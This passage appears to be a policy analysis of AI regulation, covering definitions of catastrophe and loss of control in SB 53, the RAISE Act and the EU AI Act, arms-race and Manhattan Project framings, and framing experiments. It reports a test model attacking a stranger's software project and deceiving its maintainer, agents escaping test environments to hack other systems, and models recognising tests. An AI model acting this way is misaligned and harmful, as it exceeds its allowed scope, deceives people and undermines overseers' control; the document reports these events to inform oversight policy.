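|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | Revoked, January 2025 | No figure | No figure | 10²⁶ operations | Developers report on models and safety tests |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | 10²⁶, and $100 million in cost | Developers take reasonable care and can shut models down |
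| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | No figure | No figure | 10²⁵ (presumption) | Providers reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53, California | In force | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish plans, and all report incidents in 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish plans and report in 72 hours |
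| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No vote | No figure | No figure | 10²⁶ | Developers submit models for federal testing |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No vote | No figure | No figure | Superintelligence defined by ability | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence |

### A test in July 2026

An incident that year shows how these definitions differ in practice. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The model acted against a real software project outside the institute's systems and tried to deceive its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

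Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. Its reporting duty falls on the developer, but Anthropic would not have had to report under the wording of the definition. Nobody stole the weights, and nobody died or was injured, so neither the loss-of-control clause nor the clause on actual catastrophes applies. The model did use deception, but against an outsider and not "against the frontier developer". Even if it had deceived its developer, the company could have argued that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, and the state would have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

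The case for reporting a model's attack on a bystander would have been stronger under the RAISE Act as legislators first passed it than under the version that takes effect in January. Under the earlier version, two facts would have supported a report: the model acted autonomously in a way nobody requested, and its indifference to whether the target was real looks like evidence of increased risk.

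Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the answer depends on what "loss of control" means. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the term to include any case in which a model breaks out of its testing sandbox. The institute's model did not break out, because the testers had given it internet access. Loss of control probably had not happened either if the term means that people can no longer stop a system, but it had if the term means that a system does seriously harmful things its operators did not want. The incident would meet the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, since the model had gone beyond the intended scope, but that bill uses the term to direct federal testing, not to make companies report.

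In the EU, a provider must report any "serious incident", meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attempt that fails does not obviously fit any of these categories. The Code of Practice is stricter about cybersecurity, and its signatories are expected to report serious breaches within five days, but the meaning of "serious" would again be in dispute.

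On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such tests.

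A company whose AI agent escapes onto the internet before release can point to Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The same paragraph withdraws the exemption for "testing in real world conditions", and an agent on the internet is in the real world. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, so the company can reply that an accidental escape was not a planned trial.

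The duty to reduce systemic risks gives the Commission a better argument. Recital 110 says these risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines start that lifecycle when the large training run begins. If a model was already on sale when an agent misbehaved, the exemption for work before release is even weaker. Recital 110, which copied its warning about control from a diplomatic declaration, may therefore help decide whether the act covers an actual failure of control.

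### Too speculative, or too late?

One complaint about these laws is that they regulate speculative risks, and Newsom made a version of it in his 2024 veto message. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, argues more specifically that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even the ability to help with weapons. The proposal would leave a federal centre to develop these methods together with the companies it evaluates. The framework's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability also depend on the term "severe risk", which it does not define. As a precedent, the paper cites a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had not settled which incidents must be reported.

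The charge of speculation was fairer in 2024 than it is now. Since then the UK institute has watched a model attack a stranger's project, and two companies have admitted that their agents broke into other people's systems. The step from such events to a catastrophe remains speculative. Measurement is also still difficult. Two competent laboratories could test the same model for its tendency to resist shutdown and get different results, especially now that models often detect that they are being tested.

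The opposite complaint, that the laws act too late, is the stronger one for reporting duties. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare and too harmful to rely on for lessons. California's definition would cover the AI equivalent of a crash but not most near misses. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find from their internal use of their own models. This gives officials some warning, but each company chooses what goes into its assessment.

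A lower bar has drawbacks. If every departure from instructions required a report, an agency would receive thousands a day and read few of them. Companies might also test less rigorously to avoid finding failures they would have to report. Moran's separate bill on incident reporting could help by having the Commerce Department set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. An agency can correct a bad threshold faster than a legislature can, but the department would be relying on the companies' advice about which of their failures matter.

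The same number can also be sensible in one clause and harmful in another. In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

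These are California's figures, and "evading" control is California's phrase, which recalls Biden's "evasion of human control". SB 53 uses the figures to set what a company must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may act. A threshold of 50 casualties is reasonable for planning, because companies cannot write a plan for every small harm. It is much harder to defend as a limit on emergency powers, because officials would have to show in advance that the toll would be high enough and that the danger was imminent, and they could have shown neither after the July test.

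Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused the company of dictating acceptable body counts and putting a price on life. That objection would apply equally to road safety policy, since governments price lives whenever they decide how safe a road should be. A better objection is that the brake would engage only when disaster was already near.

### "Frontier" and "foundation"

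The names of the things these laws regulate also influence the laws. Researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a large model that others adapt to many uses. The word "foundation" draws attention to what people build on top, and so to the duties a model's maker owes its customers. It also suggests solidity, which the researchers did not mean to promise. They called such models unfinished and warned that a badly built foundation is dangerous.

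"Frontier" suggests unexplored land and people brave enough to enter it. It makes the advance seem natural and singles out the leading companies, four of which adopted the label when they founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Britain made the word official that September by renaming its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The committee's early analysis of California's SB 53 describes a "foundation model", and the same sentence in its later analysis refers to a "frontier model". The enacted law combines the two, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

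A fixed computing threshold in a statute does not move with the frontier. As training budgets grow, ordinary commercial models will pass 10²⁶ operations. Meanwhile, better methods let developers produce dangerous abilities with less computing, and the best freely downloadable models trail the leaders by only months. A law limited to the frontier can therefore cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

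The EU's AI Act avoids both "frontier" and "catastrophic". Parliament's 2023 draft referred to foundation models, but the final act regulates "general-purpose AI models". For the most capable of them it uses "systemic risk", a term regulators had applied to bank failures and, since 2022, to very large online platforms. The term suits harm that spreads from one model to the many products built on it better than harm from a single rogue agent, and it is broad enough to cover discrimination as well as weapons. The Commission can change the act's 10²⁵ threshold for training compute by itself. California's law leaves such changes to the legislature and requires the state's technology department to recommend, every year from 2027, whether to redefine a frontier model.

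## What did the arms-race and Manhattan Project comparisons do to policy?

While state legislators argued over how many deaths make a catastrophe, officials in Washington mostly discussed advanced AI in the language of the atom bomb and the Cold War. They relied on three comparisons, which call for different policies:

- An arms race. A country should move fast and keep its technology away from its rival.
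- The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atom bombs. The state should fund and direct the work, and keep it secret.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Countries should accept limits and let outsiders check that they keep to them.

Inspection means showing a rival what racers try to hide, so a government can't fully commit to both.

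### From an essay to an executive order

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an online essay called "Situational Awareness". In its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would be running some kind of government project to build AGI. He presented this more as a forecast than a recommendation. He expected the leading labs to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and the government to work with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. He argued against leaving the work to start-ups because Chinese spies would steal their models and no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon. He also wanted the project to stop hostile states and terrorists from using superintelligence of their own.

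Five months later, the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, which advises Congress on China, wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a "DX" rating for their supplies. DX is the highest priority in the defence procurement system, and suppliers must fill orders with that rating before others. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

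The commission may have borrowed the comparison from Aschenbrenner, since the timing fits and both texts link AGI, the Manhattan Project and the need to beat China, but the comparison was not new in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project "for years" before the essay made it widely known. Sam Altman had compared OpenAI's ambitions to the Manhattan Project's in 2019, according to *The New York Times*. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table", and cited the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as precedents for contracts with industry. The edited interview does not mention Aschenbrenner. The essay probably made it easier to win support for the idea, but nobody has shown that the idea came from it.

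The commission also kept only part of what Aschenbrenner described. Its recommendation includes money and priority but not the secure site, the chain of command or the plan to restrain other countries. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government, without addressing whether anyone could control it.

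President Trump made both comparisons in his order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its purpose section describes "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The operative sections require the Energy Department to build a shared computing platform for science. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. All of this depended on existing or future funding from Congress.

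The link from the commission to this order is weaker than the link from the essay to the commission. The order doesn't mention the essay, the commission or AGI. The Energy Department also had its own reason to think of the Manhattan Project, since, as the order notes, its national laboratories grew out of it. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, reports that officials also compared the mission to Apollo. That comparison fits better because the mission is more open than the Manhattan Project was. The order requires security checks, but it also offers fellowships, invites universities and companies to take part, and looks for chances to work with foreign scientists.

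### Two races at a House hearing

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" and describing "a new Cold War". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told members that they were confusing two races.

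Beall described two races. The first is the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he said America should try to win. The second leads to superintelligence, and he called it "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system no matter who built it. For the commercial race he recommended tighter chip controls and faster military use of AI. For superintelligence he wanted a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and a "narrow dialogue with China" if uncontrollable systems seemed near. Beall had written beforehand that the superintelligence race could only be survived, not won, but he left that sentence out when he spoke.

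To show that insiders were afraid, Beall said that the architects of these systems were buying remote bunkers and "talking about summoning the demon". The demon phrase is distinctive and probably comes from Elon Musk, whom Beall did not name. Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Aschenbrenner had also written of a "demon". The reference to bunkers probably came from a popular book. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi displayed a remark by OpenAI's former chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing AGI, which the journalist Karen Hao had reported the month before in an extract from her book *Empire of AI*.

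Krishnamoorthi also played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix*, to show humans fighting "a rogue AI army". He then turned directly to China's "all-out push to dominate AGI", shifting the concern from losing control of AI to who would control it. But he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced a bill to that effect.

Other members treated Beall's two races as one. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony must have "scared the hell out of" many colleagues, concluded "We have got to win", and asked whether attention to safety would slow America down. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, thought too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" slow the country down. Zach Nunn called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Ritchie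 Torres wanted the same "fierce urgency", but asked Clark whether the analogy was false. Clark said it was partly false, because private companies had created the technology and still built it.

Jill Tokuda and Seth Moulton came closest to what Beall meant. Tokuda described "a race for control and governance" and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone. She had run out of time, so the witnesses had to answer in writing. Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, though he too insisted that America had to win first. Mahnken told him the world was "so far from that". Nathaniel Moran asked where the red line was, and Beall placed it at AI that can build its own successors. Moran later helped write the House "kill switch" bill of 2026. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most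 of the talk assumed that winning was what mattered, but he still counted the hearing among Congress's more serious discussions of AGI.

### What the race changed

Chip export controls are the clearest example of arms-race thinking in law now in force, and they began before the popular warnings of 2023. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The next month, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The policy drew on decades of Cold War practice and did not depend on a bestseller or open letter.

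Beall told the House committee that smugglers had still moved about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in a single year. He also warned that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through cloud services. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses much of the rental problem. It requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Early evidence suggests that the rule will hurt Chinese labs. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major model releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely.

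People have used the race comparison to argue for both stricter and looser controls. Clark argued for denying China computing power altogether. Nvidia and its allies have argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would also help America win. President Trump accepted a version of this argument in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a quarter of the revenue.

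Companies and officials have also cited the race with China to oppose regulation at home. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that OpenAI opposed limits on training with copyrighted material by warning that they would harm America's chances against China. At the June hearing, Representative Darin LaHood asked whether Congress should block state AI laws to win the competition. The Senate rejected such a moratorium by 99 votes to 1 the following week. In the December 2025 order that singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, Trump argued that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries, and he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. Here the comparison supported an actual instruction to officials, though rules against things like biased hiring software have little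 to do with China.

### An atomic agency for AI

OpenAI brought the IAEA comparison to governments. On 22 May 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote in a post on the company's website that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. For systems above some threshold of ability or computing power, an international authority would carry out inspections, require audits and limit deployment. Models below the threshold, including everything OpenAI then sold, would be exempt. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel had called for an international agency for AI in *The Economist* that April, and Altman had already cited the IAEA as a precedent in his Senate testimony.

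Three weeks after the post, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. He was answering reporters' questions about the AI executives' proposals, which is good evidence that the proposals influenced what he discussed. But only member states could create such a body, and they chose something milder. In 2024 a UN advisory group considered an agency and did not recommend one for the time being. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly "Global Dialogue", with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Like the climate panel, which Ursula von der Leyen had proposed as a model, the scientific panel assesses evidence and does not carry out inspections.

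On 23 November 2026, in his last weeks as UN secretary-general, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). This went further than his earlier requests and was closer to what the IAEA does, but his call did not give inspectors the right to enter data centres.

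Supporters of the comparison seldom mention that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons requires full inspection of states without the bomb but does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their arsenals. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would require inspections of every country except the United States and China, whose projects matter most.

### Deterrence by sabotage

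*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, took a different lesson from nuclear history. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper compares AI with mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would strike back, and calls the AI version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM.

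Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the system and endangers them if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling its training runs and in the extreme by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this will not try for a monopoly. They think the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to agree on steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and make them more open to observation.

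One weakness is that nuclear retaliation only has to deter a launch, which everyone can see. Training a model looks like ordinary business until late in the process, so a rival has to guess when to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other, a nuclear power, over apparently harmless activity. They do think a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself at great speed. The threat therefore becomes more credible, and more dangerous, as a rival's AI advances.

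If MAIM holds, the commission's proposal looks reckless, because rivals would have most reason to attack a government programme that openly aims to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues on similar grounds that such a race is self-defeating, since any superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape its makers' control. Katzke and Futerman prefer an international regime that includes China, with verification and limits on computing power.

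The paper's effect on legislation is hard to show. It recommended giving chips a way to report their location, and two months later Moolenaar and others introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. But researchers at the Center for a New American Security had published a detailed study of such features in January 2024, so the sponsors could easily have drawn on that instead.

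### How well the comparisons fit

Bomb makers needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only huge plants could produce. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to these materials. This is the strongest part of the nuclear comparison, because few companies can make the best chips, and making them requires special machinery that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. But Mahnken told the House committee that nuclear controls had worked because they covered a well-defined set of technologies that very few people held. AI chips are also well defined, but very many people hold them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months.

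A trained model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. The model is a file, whereas a second bomb needs as much uranium as the first. Beall pointed out that Chinese developers can download openly published American models and run them on chips they already own, which undercuts the controls. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which hard step America could stop China from repeating if AGI turns out to be a general input to thousands of products. Chips remain the best answer, but restricting them only slows a rival.

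Compliance is harder to verify for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as enough that someone might have made a bomb from it, and inspectors can weigh and sample these materials. An AI inspector could certainly find the largest data centres, since Epoch AI estimated that the biggest in September 2026 had a computing load of 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The inspector could also count the chips inside, but could not easily tell whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A finished model would also be hard to judge, since it may recognise a test and behave differently. An agency could therefore police computing power fairly well, but dangerous abilities much less well.

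The plainest difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development today is ownership. Kuiken was right that companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for the Manhattan Project, but the government owned the plants and the bombs. Today companies own the models and sell them to the public. They also don't need the state's money. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4% of US output, which would be $120 billion a year in today's economy of about $30 trillion. Stargate, the private venture that Nunn praised at the hearing, planned to spend $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, on one project. A government could still add secrecy and a chain of command, which Aschenbrenner mainly wanted and the commission left out.

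It is unclear whether anyone can finish an AI race first. The Manhattan Project had an obvious end, the test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the space race had one in the Moon landing. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but also says they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that matched a competent professional at everything would meet the first part of that definition but not the second, so Congress could not tell when its programme had succeeded. A race to superintelligence has a finish only if a short lead becomes permanent, for instance because the leader's AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Nobody knows whether that will happen. The bomb is not an encouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from stolen designs.

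### Does talk of a race create the race?

Critics say the arms-race comparison could help start the race it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that the race between America and China began as "a fiction" and in important ways remains one. On this view, Western executives and officials promote the story, many of them profit from it, and the real race to AGI is between American companies. But if Washington announced a crash programme, Chinese officials could not see inside it and would have to assume the worst. China would then start its own programme, which American officials would cite as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they warned America against provoking it.

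The history of the Manhattan Project supports this warning. Germany had given up any serious attempt at a bomb by 1942, although Torres told the House committee that America and Nazi Germany had been locked in a race for it. Allied investigators found strong evidence in late 1944 that Germany had stopped, but the project went on. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed inaccurate intelligence for the haste. They had accepted risks they might otherwise have refused, including a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

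Defenders of the comparisons reply that the competition is real whatever anyone calls it. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its companies now publish the best openly available models. Kuiken argued that America should expect to be surprised by China's progress and not wait for intelligence agencies to report it. A government can hide its intentions, so the absence of a declared Chinese race does little to prove that none exists.

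Much of the disagreement arises because "race" can mean either that China competes hard in AI, which is beyond dispute, or that it is sprinting towards AGI. The commissioner Jacob Helberg made the second claim to Reuters when the recommendation came out (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's report, nearly 800 pages long, contains little support for the second claim and mentions AGI only when recommending that America build it.

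Chip controls and cutting corners on safety depend on different claims about a rival. Chip controls slow a competitor whether or not it is racing, so justifying them doesn't require showing that it is, although they may also push China to make its own chips and to retaliate. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Cutting corners on safety to gain a few months makes sense only if a rival is close behind, would gain a permanent advantage by winning, and would use it worse. People who describe AI as a race usually assume all three without arguing for them.

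Competition has not prevented agreement. On 16 November 2024, three days before the commission published its recommendation, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but the two governments made it while American chip controls were in force.

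## Do framings change what legislators and voters support?

People who compare AI to the Manhattan Project presumably expect the comparison to win support. Hearing transcripts and drafts can show where a phrase came from, but not whether anyone would have acted differently without it. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a message, so that any difference between the groups afterwards must come from the message or from chance. Political scientists have run a few such experiments on American legislators and many more on the public.

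### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories get lawmakers' attention as well as facts do. (Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, is not Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act.) In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all the state legislators in the United States, more than 7,300 of them. Chance decided which of three versions each office received:

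- The narrative version told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, an innocent man whom face recognition software had matched to a crime.
- The expert version offered neutral information about AI, with a fact sheet.
- The background version, which served as the control, described the think tank and linked to its website.

Each version came in two forms, one emphasising technological competition and the other the ethics of AI, making six emails in all. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, and who registered for and attended a webinar for legislators that December.

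Emails containing a narrative raised engagement from legislative offices by 34% over the background email, and emails containing expert information raised it by 28%. The difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance. The ethics and competition emails did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held in both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

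The comparison between stories and facts is the most reliable part of this evidence. The control email was about a think tank, so some of the 28% and 34% may only show that offices would rather read about a subject than about an organisation. A click also doesn't show what the reader wanted to do. An aide who opened the story about Williams might have then supported a ban on face recognition, or decided that the police needed better software.

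### Which of the public's concerns Congress took up

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether politicians follow the public's way of describing AI. Schiff used 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 to represent the public, and compared them with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. The study used keyword lists to sort the texts into three frames (innovation, ethics and competition), and a text could have more than one.

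Schiff then estimated how many more tweets Congress sent in a week when the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong.

| Subject of the public's tweets | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Increase over the usual number | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
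| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had little influence on the public, since a similar rise in its tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. Schiff concludes that members responded to the public when it discussed AI in general or its economic promise, but not when it discussed ethics or rivalry with China.

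The result for ethics is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, which is too few to detect anything but a strong link, and 13% is not much lower than 20%. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them in three years, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%, so members must have become interested in ethics some other way. These were the years of the House hearing on facial recognition and the first Algorithmic Accountability Act, so researchers and journalists are likely sources, although the link between ethics coverage in the *Times* and tweets from Congress also fell short of significance (p = 0.079).

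People who post under #AI are also unrepresentative of the public. Many of them work in technology or sell it, and someone who has lost a benefit because of faulty software is unlikely to use the hashtag.

### How a bill about bias became a bill about black boxes

After the email experiment, the same two researchers and a colleague invited the legislators to take a survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 offices in 44 states, about 2% of those invited. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately. When asked to choose, 73% (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) called its social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something easy to address.

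The parties disagreed on more specific questions. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so their percentages could be off by 15 points either way. The gaps between the parties are too large to dismiss for that reason, but the agreement on ethics is less certain, especially because people who answer a survey about AI policy probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

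Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws, of which Idaho's is the clearest case of a change of frame accompanying a change in a law's text. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill requiring proof that pretrial risk scores, the kind of tool ProPublica had investigated, were free of bias. At the committee hearing, one member denied that the racial bias existed, and a spokesman for defence lawyers called bias in algorithms "a theoretical potential problem", unlike the unfairness of cash bail. Chaney then argued instead that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor, and said "we need to see inside the black box". The committee narrowly approved the bill, and the legislature removed the requirement to prove the absence of bias. The remaining bill, which required all the documents behind the tools to be open to public inspection without exceptions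 for trade secrets, passed unanimously.

Idaho kept disclosure but dropped its effort to address bias, so a tool there could be completely open and still flag twice as many innocent people in one group as in another. New York City's council had done nearly the reverse a year earlier, when it dropped the idea of publishing source code.

The other three laws fit the same pattern. Illinois legislators of both parties voted in 2019 to make employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms, which its supporters presented as a remedy for discrimination, passed on party lines. In 2022, some of the Republicans who had opposed it voted to restrict face recognition by the police and schools, after six academics testified in favour.

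The Idaho case is good evidence that "black box" divides American legislators less than "bias" does, but weaker evidence that words alone changed any votes. Idaho's amendment removed a difficult duty as well as a divisive word, and a less demanding bill usually attracts more support whatever its sponsor calls it. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, also helped to draft the bill. Risk scores threaten its members' business by letting courts release people without bail, so it had a reason to want the tools regulated however the bill was framed.

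### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of whether a metaphor can change policy preferences is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. About seven in ten readers of the beast version proposed more policing or punishment, compared with a little over half of readers of the virus version, who more often proposed social reforms. This gap was larger than the one between Republicans' and Democrats' answers. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

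The metaphor had an effect when it came at the start of the report but not when it came at the end, which suggests that it worked by shaping how people read the facts that followed.

In 2014 the linguists Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-ups to Thibodeau and Boroditsky's study of crime described as a beast or a virus. They added a version with no metaphor, removed other figurative language that might have reinforced the metaphors, and in two of the experiments asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had shifted since their first study, so the answer options needed revising. They reported that they again found an effect with the new options.

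A single metaphor seems able to influence people, but only somewhat and not reliably. Readers in the original study had never heard of Addison and knew only what they read in one paragraph, so the result may not apply as well to "arms race" or "black box." Much of the public knew similarly little about AI before 2022, but knows more now.

Most research on AI metaphors has not tested whether they change political support. *From tools to thieves* (2025), for example, collected the metaphors that members of the public use for AI to find out what they think of it. The earlier experiments it cites on human and non-human metaphors were about chatbot design. Neither kind of study shows whether support for a licensing law would change if its sponsor called AI a tool instead of a creature.

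### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the 2023 extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from the harms AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about catastrophic risks from AI. A second group saw headlines about present harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they all read alike.

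The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with seeing no headlines. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% threshold three or four would appear true by chance.

| What people rated | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
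| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

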